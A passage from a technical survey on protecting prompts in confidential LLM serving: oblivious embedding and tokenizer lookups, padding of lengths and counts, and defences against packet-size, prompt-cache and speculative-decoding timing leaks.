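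The resulting model was slightly worse than the original after similar training, with a perplexity of 15.0, compared with 14.6 with the table. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a value of 15 corresponds to choosing among 15 equally likely tokens. Because perplexity is an average over all tokens, the losses could be larger on rare words or particular tasks. An operator would also have to repeat any tests of the model's behaviour and safety after changing all its weights. Saving 0.02 seconds would not justify that work for a single conversation.

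Deep hash embedding doesn't save memory in GPT-2 either, because the model still needs the embedding table in its last layer to compute the scores of possible next tokens. The hash embedding network added 56 megabytes, or 4%, to the model, while storing the table in ORAM added 38%.

After training, the operator can run the network once for every token in the vocabulary and save the results as a new table. The server could then use deep hash embedding for prompts and Circuit ORAM for single tokens during decoding. This choice would reveal nothing new because it would depend only on the number of tokens, which Umar and colleagues treat as public.

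### How the best method changes with size

Umar and colleagues also tested recommendation models, which have many tables of very different sizes. With rows of 64 values, 32 lookups at a time and one thread, scanning was fastest for tables of up to about 3,300 rows, and deep hash embedding was faster for larger ones. One advertising model had 26 tables, the largest with about ten million rows. Scanning all of them took 45 seconds, Circuit ORAM took 39.9 milliseconds, and scanning the small tables while using deep hash embedding for the large ones took 17.5 milliseconds.

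A language model's vocabulary is far above that threshold, but its rows are also much longer, and this favours the scan. For GPT-2, Umar and colleagues set *k* and the width of the hidden layers to twice the vector length *d* and used four layers of weights. The network therefore has

3 × (2*d*)² + 2*d* × *d* = 14*d*²

weights, while the table has *n* × *d* values. If the same proportions held for longer vectors, the sizes in millions would be:

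| Vector length *d* | Network weights | Table with 50,257 rows | Table with 128,256 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 15 | 51 | 131 |
| 4,096 | 235 | 206 | 525 |
| 8,192 | 940 | 412 | 1,051 |

For GPT-2 medium, the network is less than a third the size of the table. For a table with 128,256 rows, the network is a little under half the table's size when vectors have 4,096 values, and nearly as large as the table when they have 8,192. With GPT-2's smaller vocabulary, the network is larger than the table at 4,096 values. Umar and colleagues timed lookups for vectors of up to 8,192 values and found deep hash embedding fastest for large batches, but they compared it with a scan that made a separate pass for each token. A single scan shared by all the tokens might well be faster for the longest vectors.

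A layer of a GPT-2-style transformer has about 12*d*² weights, so deep hash embedding adds slightly more work than one extra layer. Its share of total time is about 5% for GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, and less for a deeper model. Its effect on quality is harder to predict, because Umar and colleagues did not train a larger language model with it.

### Tokenization on the user's device

The study assumes that the user's device tokenizes the prompt and turns the reply back into text, so the server handles only token numbers. This is feasible because companies often publish their tokenizers, even for proprietary models, so that customers can count tokens and estimate their bills. The embedding lookup is then the first step on the server that depends on the text, so protecting it closes the first leak.

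If the tokenizer runs on the server's CPU instead, as in the pipeline Lee and colleagues describe, protecting only the embedding table would achieve little, because the tokenizer's lookups would already expose the prompt.

### Keeping the table in GPU memory

For a model that runs on a GPU, the protection with the least overhead is to keep the embedding table in GPU memory and do an ordinary lookup. A 1.05-gigabyte table takes up a little over 1% of an 80-gigabyte H100's memory. Rajat and colleagues, like Lee and colleagues, assume that the host cannot see accesses to GPU memory. Recommendation tables can exceed hundreds of gigabytes, so their operators often keep them in CPU memory, but a language model's table rarely needs to be there.

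The operator has to check that the serving program does the lookup on the GPU and that the GPU does not share a cache with the CPU. Xu and colleagues recovered words from both prompts and replies in their attack on Apple's M1. Replies gave a cleaner signal because the GPU looks up exactly one embedding row at each step.

If researchers found a similar leak in server GPUs, operators could still scan the whole table. An H100 reads its memory at 2 to 3 terabytes per second, depending on the version, so a scan would take about half a millisecond or less. With 20 milliseconds between tokens, the scan would slow the reply by at most about 3%, without any change to the model.

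## Hiding the tokenizer's lookups

A confidential AI server usually tokenizes prompts on the CPU. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a set-up with an H100 where a CPU process handles the plaintext and tokenizes it, then launches the model's work on the GPU.

The methods for hiding embedding lookups are poorly suited to tokenization. A tokenizer makes about 15 lookups per token, many of which depend on the results of earlier ones, whereas a program looks up only one embedding per token and knows all of a prompt's tokens beforehand.

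### Byte-pair encoding on one word

Byte-pair encoding began in 1994 as a way to compress data. *LLBPE* (Kovilur, Shekar and Azad, 2026) explains that the original algorithm repeatedly replaced the most frequent pair of neighbouring bytes with an unused byte. In "aaabdaaabac", it replaces "aa" with Z, which gives "ZabdZabac", and then replaces "ab" with Y.

Developers of language models run a similar procedure once, on a large collection of text, and save the merges as a ranked table. The tokenizer splits the prompt into words, then applies the saved merges to each word, best rank first.

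Lee and colleagues trace this process in the tokenizer library from Hugging Face, which many servers use. For the word "_BPE", where "_" stands for the preceding space, the program works as follows:

| Pieces so far | New lookups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| _, B, P, E | Each of the four characters, in the vocabulary table | Their token numbers |
| _, B, P, E | _ + B, B + P and P + E, in the merge table | _ + B has the best rank (426) and merges |
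| _B, P, E | _B + P | P + E now has the best rank (1,687) and merges |
| _B, PE | _B + PE | No rule applies, so the program stops |

That makes nine lookups for two tokens, if the program stores the ranks it has already found. A longer token takes more lookups. The word "_fast" becomes a single token after four merges, which need 12 to 14 lookups depending on their order. Lee and colleagues measured averages of 15.5 lookups per token for Llama 3.1, 14.9 for Qwen3 and 20.2 for Gemma 3.

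The program cannot look up "_B" with "P" until it has merged "_" with "B". An observer who sees the first three merge lookups learns which pair was merged only when "_B" appears in the next one. A host that knows the tables can therefore replay the merges and recover the tokens. Lee and colleagues explain this leak but did not carry out an attack on the library. The TDXRay experiments used llama.cpp, which looks up whole fragments of text.

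Two common shortcuts also leak information. Llama 3.1's tokenizer skips the merges when a whole word is already in the vocabulary, which reveals that the word is there. The library also caches recent results, and the cache's hits and misses depend on the prompt. Lee and colleagues turned off both shortcuts and checked that removing the first didn't change any tokens.

A linear scan would be far too slow for this many lookups. Llama 3.1 has 128,000 vocabulary entries and 280,147 merge rules. At 16 bytes each, they fill 6.5 megabytes, so each scan would take about 33 microseconds at 200 gigabytes per second. The 15.5 lookups per token would then take about 0.5 milliseconds, while an H100 takes 0.04 milliseconds per token to run all of prefill for an eight-billion-parameter model.

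### The first test of an oblivious map

Hornetz and colleagues tested a defence alongside their attack. They stored the Llama 3.2 vocabulary in an oblivious map, an ORAM-based table that finds entries by key, and looked up 100,000 tokens from Wikipedia articles. Each lookup took 52 to 369 times as long as in the standard C++ hash table, depending on key size.

The map needs keys of one fixed size, and Llama 3.2's longest token is 128 bytes long. Limiting keys to 32 bytes would exclude 3,976 tokens, but these make up only 0.0018% of the tokens in the articles. Limiting keys to 8 bytes would exclude about 10% of the article tokens.

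Even the slow lookups took only microseconds, so Hornetz and colleagues called the overhead acceptable. Lee and colleagues cite the same figures as evidence that the defence is impractical. Both views are defensible because the effect on users depends on the prompt's length. If a lookup takes 3 microseconds and a token needs 15.5 lookups, each token takes about 47 microseconds. This would delay a 100-token prompt by about 5 milliseconds, which no user would notice. On a long prompt, however, the tokenizer would take slightly longer than the GPU's 40 microseconds per token and would roughly double the wait.

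The test covered one table on a desktop processor, not a complete tokenizer in a TDX guest, so its ratios are not comparable with end-to-end delays. For long prompts, Hornetz and colleagues suggested an approach based on private set intersection, which finds the items that two lists share without revealing the others, but they left it to future work.

### Four slower designs

Lee and colleagues put several protected designs into the Hugging Face library and timed the whole Llama 3.1 tokenizer. Ordinary tokenization takes about 7% of the time to first token on average, so a slowdown affects the user according to

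new delay ÷ old delay = 1 + 0.07 × (tokenizer slowdown − 1).

| Design | Measured tokenizer slowdown | Delay implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-based ORAM (Circuit ORAM) | 19.3 times | 2.3 times |
| Square-root ORAM | 114.1 times | 8.9 times |
| Square-root ORAM, leaving out rebuilds | 3.6 times | 1.18 times |
| Tokenizer moved to the GPU | 631.7 times | 45 times |

In tests on four models, the tree-based ORAM raised the time to first token to 3.1 times the ordinary delay on average and 5.1 times in the worst case, Gemma 3 with four billion parameters (Gemma-4B).

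Square-root ORAM may be workable with a larger stash, which makes reshuffles less frequent. Each lookup is fast because it only reads one block and scans the stash, but the reshuffle is slow and runs every time the stash fills. Llama 3.1's two tables have about 408,000 entries, so a stash of the usual square-root size has 639 places. At 15.5 lookups per token, it fills after 41 tokens, and a 1,000-token prompt would trigger 24 reshuffles. A stash of 16,000 places would fill only about every 1,030 tokens.

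### How OTRO avoids the rebuilds

OTRO, the system that Lee and colleagues built, keeps the cheap lookups of square-root ORAM and moves the rebuilds into the background. It can do so because tokenizer tables never change. The server can hold many copies of them, each in a different secret order, and no copy ever has to catch up with changes made to another. A lookup goes as follows:

1. The program hashes the string or pair it wants, using only the processor's registers. The result is the number of a bucket with room for 16 entries.
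2. It scans the current copy's stash for that bucket.
3. It calculates the bucket's place in the current copy from a secret key, again in registers, and reads the bucket. If the bucket was already in the stash, it reads an unused dummy instead.
4. It checks all 16 entries for the one it wants.
5. After a fixed number of lookups, it moves to the next copy, and a background thread reshuffles the used one with an oblivious bitonic sort.

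An ordinary hash table also computes a hash in registers, but then reads from an address that the hash determines. In OTRO, the hash gives only a bucket number, and the secret order hides where that bucket is stored. Vocabulary entries and merge rules share the same buckets, so the host cannot tell which kind of lookup it sees.

The hashing helps even without the copies. OTRO's hash gives each key one possible place, while the oblivious map used by Hornetz and colleagues gives each key two and has to read both. With the same tree-based ORAM, this difference cut the time to first token by a factor of 1.63 to 1.83 for three of the models.

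A pool large enough to serve the longest prompt without any rebuilds would need about 115 copies. OTRO needs fewer because it divides the prompt into chunks, of 1,024 words for Llama in the load tests. While the GPU runs prefill on one chunk, the CPU tokenizes the next and rebuilds used copies. The pool then has only to keep up with the GPU:

copies rebuilt per second ≥ lookups per token × tokens per second ÷ lookups per copy.

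For Llama 3.1, the right side is 15.5 × 25,000 ÷ 16,000, or about 24.2 copies per second. Lee and colleagues report these rates:

| Model | Copies used per second at full prefill speed | Copies rebuilt per second | Copies in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 24.2 | 28.0 | 29 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 24.8 | 30.8 | 26 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 16.6 | 13.6 | 40 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 48.1 | 13.6 | 40 |

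Gemma-4B fails the condition by a wide margin. Its large tables are slow to rebuild, and the model is small, so the GPU finishes prefill before the CPU can restore the copies. Lee and colleagues state that the other three models pass, but by their own figures the 12-billion-parameter Gemma narrowly fails too. It still did well on single prompts, probably because the pool starts full and prefill slows down on long texts. A server that received such prompts back to back might run short of copies.

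The rebuilds also occupy processor cores. For Llama, the reported rates and pool sizes imply that one rebuild takes a thread a little over a second. At 24.2 rebuilds per second, about 25 threads would be busy on the test machine, which has 64 virtual processors, whenever the GPU ran prefill at full speed. Lee and colleagues do not count this as an overhead, but an operator would have to provide the cores.

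### Delay, load and memory

The tests ran in an Intel TDX virtual machine with an H100, on prompts of 2,000 to 100,000 words. OTRO compares with the unprotected server as follows:

| Model | Unprotected, 2,000 words | OTRO, 2,000 words | Unprotected, 100,000 words | OTRO, 100,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 126 ms | 1.8 to 2.1 times | 15.8 s | 2.4% shorter |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 147 ms | 1.8 to 2.1 times | 18.5 s | 2.4% shorter |
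| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 168 ms | 1.8 to 2.1 times | 11.1 s | 4.1% shorter |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 108 ms | Not stated | 4.4 s | 1.4 to 1.9 times |

The last entry gives the range for all prompts longer than 16,000 words. For the other models, the ratio is worst on short prompts, because the GPU sits idle until the first chunk is ready. The delay is still small, about 260 milliseconds for 2,000 words. Most chat messages are much shorter, and Lee and colleagues did not time any. At the speed they report, the roughly 1,800 lookups for a 100-word message should take about 6 milliseconds, before any padding.

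An oblivious tokenizer cannot really be faster than an ordinary one. OTRO was faster on long prompts because it overlapped tokenization with prefill, while the unprotected server tokenized the whole prompt first. At 100,000 words, ordinary tokenization takes 4% of Llama's time to first token, and an unprotected server could overlap nearly all of it with prefill too. OTRO would be about 2% slower than such a server. The unprotected tokenizer also ran without its cache, so a normal installation would probably be faster still. Even so, OTRO's overhead on long prompts is small.

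Without overlapping, the same pool of copies in OTRO increased the delay by 24% to 71% at 100,000 words.

Lee and colleagues also tested Llama with many requests arriving at random. With 4,000-word prompts and the heaviest load, OTRO completed 4.40 requests per second and the unprotected server 4.45. The slowest 1% of requests waited at least 17.9 seconds for a first token with OTRO and 17.2 seconds on the unprotected server, a gap of 4.4%. But nearly all of that wait was queueing, and few services would run so close to their limit. The lightest load tested is more relevant to an interactive service, and there those waits were 2.3 and 1.8 seconds, a gap of 28%.

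A tokenizer using the oblivious map from the TDXRay paper never exceeded about 0.9 requests per second in the same test, because its ORAM can serve only one lookup at a time.

OTRO's pool takes 1.2 to 2.4 gigabytes, depending on the model, and rebuilds temporarily need additional memory somewhat larger than the pool itself. A tree-based ORAM with OTRO's hashing needs only 56 to 112 megabytes. The difference is unimportant on a server with hundreds of gigabytes of memory.

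### What the proof leaves out

Lee and colleagues prove that if two prompts cause the same number of lookups, no feasible computation can distinguish their lookup traces. The hash and the secret order produce no memory accesses of their own. The choice of copy and the timing of rebuilds depend only on the number of lookups so far. Within a copy, each request goes to a slot that looks random to the host.

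One step of the proof is loosely worded. It treats the slots as independent, but the program never reads a slot twice between rebuilds, so each read leaves one fewer slot for the next. The result still holds because this is equally true for every prompt.

The theorem covers only the tokenizer's table lookups. The merge loop keeps the pieces of the current word in a small buffer, and its accesses to that buffer depend on the text. Lee and colleagues say that these accesses reveal at most the word's length and its number of tokens, which the length of the input already reveals. This understates the leak, because a prompt's total length does not reveal the length of each word. "The patient has diabetes" has words of 3, 7, 3 and 8 letters. With such a sequence from several sentences, a host could pick out one text from a list of likely ones, but it could not read arbitrary text. Nobody has measured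 how reliably a host could observe these lengths.

OTRO also leaves the earlier word-splitting step unchanged. That step works directly on the prompt, and Kovilur and colleagues describe it as full of branches and backtracking. The paper's conclusion that OTRO reduces the observable trace to the prompt's length is therefore too strong. A complete solution would need an oblivious splitter and a merge loop that uses masks to update a fixed-size buffer. Lee and colleagues leave the merge loop to future work.

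Step 4 of the lookup has a smaller gap, because the program compares the entries with the key using a branch that depends on the secret. Lee and colleagues note that their assumed observer, who sees cache lines of data, would miss this, but that an observer who could monitor the processor's branch predictor might detect it. Replacing the branch with a conditional move would fix the problem.

A bucket of 16 entries takes up 256 bytes, so 16,000 buckets would fill 4.1 megabytes. No processor core can read that much memory in the 2 microseconds or so that the stash scan takes, so the program presumably scans only the bucket numbers. If it then fetched the matching bucket directly from the stash, the address would show when the prompt last used that bucket, and so reveal repeats. Lee and colleagues do not explain how OTRO prevents this, so a reviewer would have to check the published code.

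### Hiding the reply

The detokenizer, which turns the reply back into text, is much easier to protect. It needs one lookup per token, the token's number is the index, and the lookups arrive tens of milliseconds apart. OTRO uses an ordinary Circuit ORAM and pads every entry to the length of the longest string so that the entry's size reveals nothing. The time between tokens stayed within 1% of the unprotected server's, and the ORAM took 50 to 68 megabytes.

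A linear scan might work as well, with no randomness and less code to check. The longest token in Llama 3.1's vocabulary is 256 bytes, so a table with every entry padded to that length is about 33 megabytes. A server that reads 200 gigabytes per second could scan it in 0.2 milliseconds.

### Tokenizing on the GPU

The slowdown of 631.7 times that Lee and colleagues measured on a GPU does not reflect what GPU tokenizers can do. They attribute it to the merge sequence, which sends the GPU's parallel threads down different paths. But Kadamba and Jaisankar (2026), in *GPUTOK*, got very different results by having many threads work together on each merge. These are their times in milliseconds:

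| Tokens | Hugging Face on CPU | tiktoken (OpenAI's tokenizer) on CPU | GPUTOK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 4.21 | 1.92 | 4.98 |
| About 1,000 | 12.7 | 6.32 | 9.42 |
| About 4,000 | 49.4 | 22.1 | 14.5 |
| About 131,000 | 1,673 | 598.1 | 53.4 |

The paper's text reports a speedup of about 1.7 times over tiktoken on the longest inputs, but the times in its table give a speedup of 11 times. Either way, a GPU tokenizer can match a CPU one at ordinary prompt lengths.

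Other GPU tokenizers gain speed by giving up exactness. *BlockBPE* (2025) leaves out the word-splitting step, which slightly lowers the quality of the generated text. Kovilur and colleagues' tokenizer ran up to 24.6 times as fast as CPU tokenizers, but it never merges across the boundaries between blocks of threads, and its output was 96% to 99% similar to Hugging Face's. A service that wants the model to behave exactly as tested would need the tokens to stay the same. Kadamba and Jaisankar's GPUTOK matched their own CPU reference program exactly, but according to Kovilur and colleagues it also skips word-splitting, so it may not always match the model's official tokenizer.

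Moving the merges to the GPU would hide them only under the usual assumption about GPU memory, and some of the work would stay on the CPU. GPUTOK uses the CPU to convert each byte of the prompt to its first token number, using a table of 256 entries. The host could learn a good deal about each character from an ordinary lookup in this table, but the table is small enough to scan in full each time. The splitter that Kovilur and colleagues use follows a path through a tree of states that depends on the text, and this path would be harder to hide. None of these programs has run in a GPU enclave. An exact GPU tokenizer with an oblivious first step could be simpler than OTRO and is worth testing.

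### Tokenizing on the user's device

The user's device could also tokenize and detokenize the text, as Umar and colleagues assumed in their study of embeddings. With the embedding table in GPU memory, the server would then need neither ORAM nor extra cores.

The server software vLLM already supports something close to this. Its *Renderer APIs* separate text conversion from the model, so the model's server receives and returns tokens. They are intended mainly for separate front-end machines without GPUs. If the same host controls those machines, the leak only moves there, but a phone app could use the same kind of interface.

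Besides looking up tokens, the device would need the right tokenizer for each model and the template that turns a conversation into a single prompt. According to vLLM's documentation, a program also has to process the reply by cutting it at agreed stop phrases, separating the model's reasoning from its answer, and recognizing requests to use tools. To do this correctly, the program may need every token of the prompt as well as the reply.

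Converting tokens to text and back can also change them, because the same text can correspond to several token sequences. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* describes this problem in the training of AI agents. If a device stores a reply as text and tokenizes it again for the next turn, the model may receive different tokens from those it produced. The device can avoid this by keeping the original token numbers. The server has to reject numbers reserved for its own markers, because a dishonest user could otherwise insert them.

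These are manageable engineering tasks for a plain chat app, and the gain is large because the leak disappears without a proof about memory accesses. The approach works less well for an assistant that searches the web or reads files stored on the server. The text it retrieves has never been on the user's device, so the server would have to tokenize it or send it to the device and wait for the tokens. Such a service would still need an oblivious tokenizer for that text, as would one that accepts requests from ordinary web browsers or older apps that send only text.

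Apple adds a different kind of protection for its service on Google Cloud, whose processors use TDX. To stop side-channel attacks, it supplements confidential computing by requiring that outsiders be able to inspect the host's software. Apple leaves the tokenizer's lookups unchanged and tries to ensure that the host isn't running anything that would record them.

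## Padding lengths, counts and response times

ORAM does not hide how many requests a program makes, so a host can learn something from that number even if the addresses reveal nothing.

Four quantities are visible when a server answers a prompt:

| What the host observes | Where it shows | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Input length | Size of the encrypted request | Which of several known documents the user pasted in |
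| Number of memory accesses | Page faults and cache activity | Which of several texts of the same length the user sent |
| Output length | Total size or duration of the reply | The language of a translation, or a yes instead of a no |
| Timing | Delay before the first token, and gaps between tokens | Whether the server had seen the same opening before, or how predictable the reply is |

Anyone on the network between the user and the server can observe all of these except the memory accesses.

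### Three ways to pad

Padding replaces an exact value *n* with a larger, rounded one, and the program does dummy work to make up the difference.

- **Padding to a maximum** turns every *n* into the largest value the service accepts.
- **Padding to buckets** uses a public list of sizes, such as the powers of two, and raises *n* to the next size on the list.
- **Padding to a multiple** raises *n* to the next multiple of a public number *B*.

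If the observer can see *m* different values, one observation reveals at most log₂ *m* bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates. It reveals that much only if all *m* values are equally likely. For a service that accepts prompts of up to 131,072 tokens, the schemes compare as follows:

| Length the host sees | Possible values | Most it can reveal | A 300-token prompt becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
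| Exact | 131,072 | 17 bits | 300 |
| Next multiple of 1,024 | 128 | 7 bits | 1,024 |
| Next power of two | 18 | 4.2 bits | 512 |
| Maximum | 1 | 0 bits | 131,072 |

Padding to the next power of two suits short prompts because the dummy tokens never outnumber the real ones. For long prompts, it is better to pad to the next multiple of 1,024 tokens, since up to 1,023 extra tokens make little difference.

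### Rounding up OTRO's lookups

OTRO rounds the number of lookups up to a multiple of 1,600, a tenth of what one copy of its tables can serve. After a prompt that requires 5,000 lookups, the program makes 1,400 dummy lookups to reach 6,400. Lee and colleagues report that the largest possible padding, 1,599 dummy lookups, takes 91.5 milliseconds. At that rate, 1,400 take about 80 milliseconds, before any overlap with the GPU's work.

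That time seems too long. It implies 57 microseconds per dummy lookup, while the reported speeds for real lookups imply about 3.6 microseconds. At the faster rate, the padding would take 5 milliseconds. If dummy lookups were 16 times slower, the host could recognize them by their timing and the padding would fail.

Lee and colleagues expect most of the padding to run while the GPU is already processing the prompt. This overlap could undermine the padding, because the host can see when encrypted data moves from the CPU to the GPU. If the last tokens leave before the dummy lookups begin, the host can count the lookups up to that moment. Their theorem does not rule this out. A cautious program would finish the padding before sending the last tokens and accept the full delay.

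### What 20,000 known prompts can show

Lee and colleagues measured what the counts reveal using 20,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. They assumed that the host has the whole list and that each prompt is equally likely, so identifying one takes log₂ 20,000 = 14.29 bits of information.

| What the host sees | Bits revealed | Bits left | Candidates left, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
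| Length in bytes | 8.75 | 5.54 | 47 |
| Length and exact number of lookups | 12.69 | 1.60 | 3 |
| Length and lookups rounded up to a multiple of 800 | 8.79 | 5.50 | 45 |
| Length and lookups rounded up to a multiple of 1,600 | 8.76 | 5.53 | 46 |

The exact count is surprisingly revealing, because length almost determines it. On this data,

lookups ≈ 3.20 × length in bytes + 11.26,

and the formula accounts for 99% of the variation. But the small remainder is enough to separate prompts of the same length. Two prompts of 1,560 bytes might make 4,950 and 5,050 lookups, for example. Rounding turns both into 6,400, and the count then helps the host only when two prompts of equal length fall on either side of a multiple.

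Rounding to 800 looks better than rounding to 1,600, since it halves the maximum dummy work and reveals only 0.03 bits more. Rounding to 16,000 would take up to ten times as much dummy work as 1,600 and reveal about 0.01 bits less.

A closed set like this is a fair way to compare padding schemes. It also represents the real danger that a host has a list of likely texts, such as form letters or leaked documents. It cannot show how often a host would identify a prompt that is not on any list, and the host could not read such a prompt from its length and count alone.

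Lee and colleagues call their analysis a conservative upper bound on the attacker's advantage because real prompts are far more varied. That is reasonable for the chance of identifying the exact prompt, but not for the number of bits revealed. A typical length left only about 47 candidates, so the count could have revealed at most 5.54 more bits. Among millions of prompts, it might reveal more than that.

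Long prompts are also easier to identify than the averages indicate. For those over 500 bytes, length alone left less than 1.1 bits of uncertainty, or about two candidates, so padding the count hardly protects them. The analysis also leaves out the number of tokens, which the host may be able to infer from how long prefill takes.

### Padding the prompt itself

Hiding the length requires padding at every stage. The user's device has to pad the encrypted message, the tokenizer has to make as many lookups as any text in the bucket could need, and the GPU has to process dummy tokens. The dummy tokens can go after the real ones, where they do not affect the results for the prompt because each token in these models attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The program can mask the dummy tokens during decode.

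Padding each prompt to the next power of two nearly doubles the length of a prompt just above a power of two. If lengths are spread evenly between two consecutive powers, the average prompt is three-quarters of the padded length, so padding increases the total number of tokens by a third.

Lee and colleagues' measurements of Llama 3.1 on an H100 give an idea of the delay. Processing 256 tokens takes roughly 19 milliseconds and processing 512 takes 25, so padding a short chat message adds at most about 6 milliseconds. For longer prompts, the table shows the worst case, in which the length doubles:

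| Prompt before padding | Time to first token | After doubling | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 words | 0.13 s | 0.24 s | 0.12 s |
| 8,000 words | 0.49 s | 0.87 s | 0.38 s |
| 32,000 words | 2.7 s | 7.7 s | 5.0 s |

The delay grows faster than the prompt length because the work of computing attention grows with the square of that length. Padding every prompt to a maximum of 100,000 words would cause a delay of 15.8 seconds even for a greeting.

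### Packet sizes in streamed replies

Chat services usually stream a reply, sending each piece of text as soon as it is ready. TLS, the encryption used on the web, adds a constant number of bytes to each message, so differences in size remain. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek's chatbot sent one token per packet with 102 bytes of fixed data, so a 107-byte packet held a token of five characters. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) reports that an attack published in 2024 used such token lengths to reconstruct about 27% of replies.

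Other attackers look only for a topic. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to tell 100 phrasings of a question about the legality of money laundering from 11,716 unrelated questions, using only the sizes and timing of encrypted packets. They tested 28 commercial models and project that, for 17 of them, an observer could catch a fifth of the target conversations without false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was about the topic.

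The test was too small to support that projection. For four of the 17 models, the projected precision (the share of flagged conversations that really are on the topic) falls from 100% to 10.5% when the observer tries to catch half of the on-topic conversations. A single false alarm among about 2,300 background questions would produce exactly that fall. The 100% therefore means that no false alarm occurred among a few thousand questions, which is weak evidence about a network carrying millions. The classifiers clearly detect the topic, but it remains uncertain how useful they would be for mass surveillance.

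Attackers do better in narrower settings. Zhang and colleagues collected traffic from medical and legal questions built from templates, covering ten topics in each field. A classifier identified the medical topic in 98.2% of cases for DeepSeek's chatbot and 73.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4o through its programming interface (API), where each packet usually holds two tokens. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks on Cloud LLM Services*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts into six broad categories with 76.7% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. Their 60,000 recordings came from only 60 different prompts, so accuracy on new questions could be lower.

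### What providers have changed

OpenAI now adds a random-length field of random text to each piece of a streamed reply. Microsoft's Azure copied the idea, and Mistral added a similar field. *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's announcement of the attack, also lists xAI among the providers with protections. OpenAI's padding is on by default, according to its developer documentation (*Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*), but a developer who trusts the network can turn it off to save bandwidth.

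McDonald and Bar Or measured three defences with a score that rises towards 100% as a classifier catches more target conversations with fewer false alarms. They chose a model, GPT-4o mini, on which the defences worked poorly:

| Defence | Score before | Score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly more traffic |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
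| Injecting fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Microsoft considers the remaining risk on Azure no longer practical, but this is a judgement about current attacks, and the 92.9% score shows that much of the signal remains. Random padding is also weaker than rounding when someone repeats a request, because the random amounts average out.

An application can also undo a provider's protection when it relays replies to users. Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini chatbots padded and grouped their traffic, while most APIs only grouped tokens. Applications built on an API often unpack the provider's reply and stream it one token at a time. When an application built on GPT-4o did this, the attack's accuracy at identifying topics returned to 92.0%.

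An enclave has to pad a reply before the reply leaves protected memory. If a gateway outside the enclave adds the padding, the host sees the original sizes.

### Prefix caching

Prefix caching reuses stored attention results, so the first token of a response arrives sooner when the prompt begins like an earlier one. If customers share a cache, one can submit a guess at another's prompt and tell from the delay whether the openings match.

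*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) reports tests of 17 API providers in September and October 2024. Eight of the providers cached prompts, and seven of those shared the cache among all customers. Most have since separated their caches by account or organization, according to Fahey's *CacheProbe* (2026), which found no sharing between accounts at OpenAI, Groq or Fireworks in late 2025.

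Sharing reappeared when Fahey reached the same providers through OpenRouter, a gateway that sends its customers' requests under its own credentials, so that they all look like one organization to a provider. Groq served one OpenRouter user's text from another's cache in every test, and OpenAI did so in 4.8%. Fahey detected this from a reply field giving the number of tokens that came from the cache, so equalizing response times would not have hidden it. The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own provider credentials.

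Separating caches slows replies when many customers use the same opening text. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) measured a 45% increase in the median time to first token for a 14-billion-parameter model. They propose keeping the shared cache and delaying suspicious replies. Their system counts how many different continuations users have tried after a sensitive opening. Once the count passes a limit, the system makes cached replies as slow as uncached ones, shifting the whole stream so that the delayed tokens do not arrive in a burst. The GPU can process other requests during the delay, and throughput was up to 1.6 times that of separate caches.

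This protects customers from one another but not from the host, which Yan and Zhang assume is trustworthy. A malicious host could see when the GPU actually finished, so an enclave operator should still share only public text.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding makes the speed of a reply depend on its content. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) explains that a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. If the large model accepts them, the server can send several tokens after one step of that model. If it rejects the first, the server sends only one. Predictable phrases therefore arrive in larger groups than unusual ones.

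Wei and colleagues recorded these patterns for 50 medical questions. On a remote server running Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, they identified the question from packet sizes with 77.6% accuracy when the model's replies varied little, and 24% at a more random setting. Guessing would be right 2% of the time. Accuracy from the delays between packets was at most 14.4%, because network traffic and server load altered the delays. In tests of three other drafting methods, rewording the questions reduced accuracy to between 19% and 40%.

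They then tested defences on several drafting methods. The table gives results for one that drafts from the reply's own earlier words and one that copies from a store of old conversations:

| Defence | Accuracy, earlier words | Accuracy, stored conversations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 100% | None |
| Sending the tokens of 20 steps together | 9% | 52% | Text appears in bursts |
| Adding up to 48 random bytes | Near 2% | 27% | 5 to 8 times the text bytes |
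| Padding every packet to 1,024 bytes | 2% | 2% | 230 times the text bytes |

The last figure overstates the overhead because it counts only the text. DeepSeek's API already sends about 264 bytes of other data with each group of tokens, so padding would make the packets only about five times larger. A 300-token reply sent one token at a time would take about 300 kilobytes, less than many photographs.

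Turning speculative decoding off removes this leak but loses a speedup of two to five times. If the speedup is twofold, the 6.5-second reply in the earlier example would take about 12.5 seconds without it.

### Sending at a fixed rate

A server could keep the speedup and hide the pattern by sending packets of one size at fixed intervals. If it sent 1,024 bytes every 100 milliseconds, made up of whatever tokens were ready plus filler, each token would wait an average of 50 milliseconds and the 6.5-second reply would take about 67 kilobytes. A delay this short seems worth accepting to hide the gaps completely, though McDonald and Bar Or prefer fake packets at random times because they don't delay the text.

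The filler has to start as soon as the request arrives, or the first packet reveals the time to first token. It also has to continue after the reply ends, or the duration reveals the output length. *Time Will Tell* (2024) emphasizes that the length leak is inherent in generating one token at a time, so an operator cannot turn it off as they could an optional speedup. Rounding the stream up to 10 seconds would hide the difference between a 6.5-second reply and a 9-second one. This padding does not delay the reply, because the full text has already arrived.

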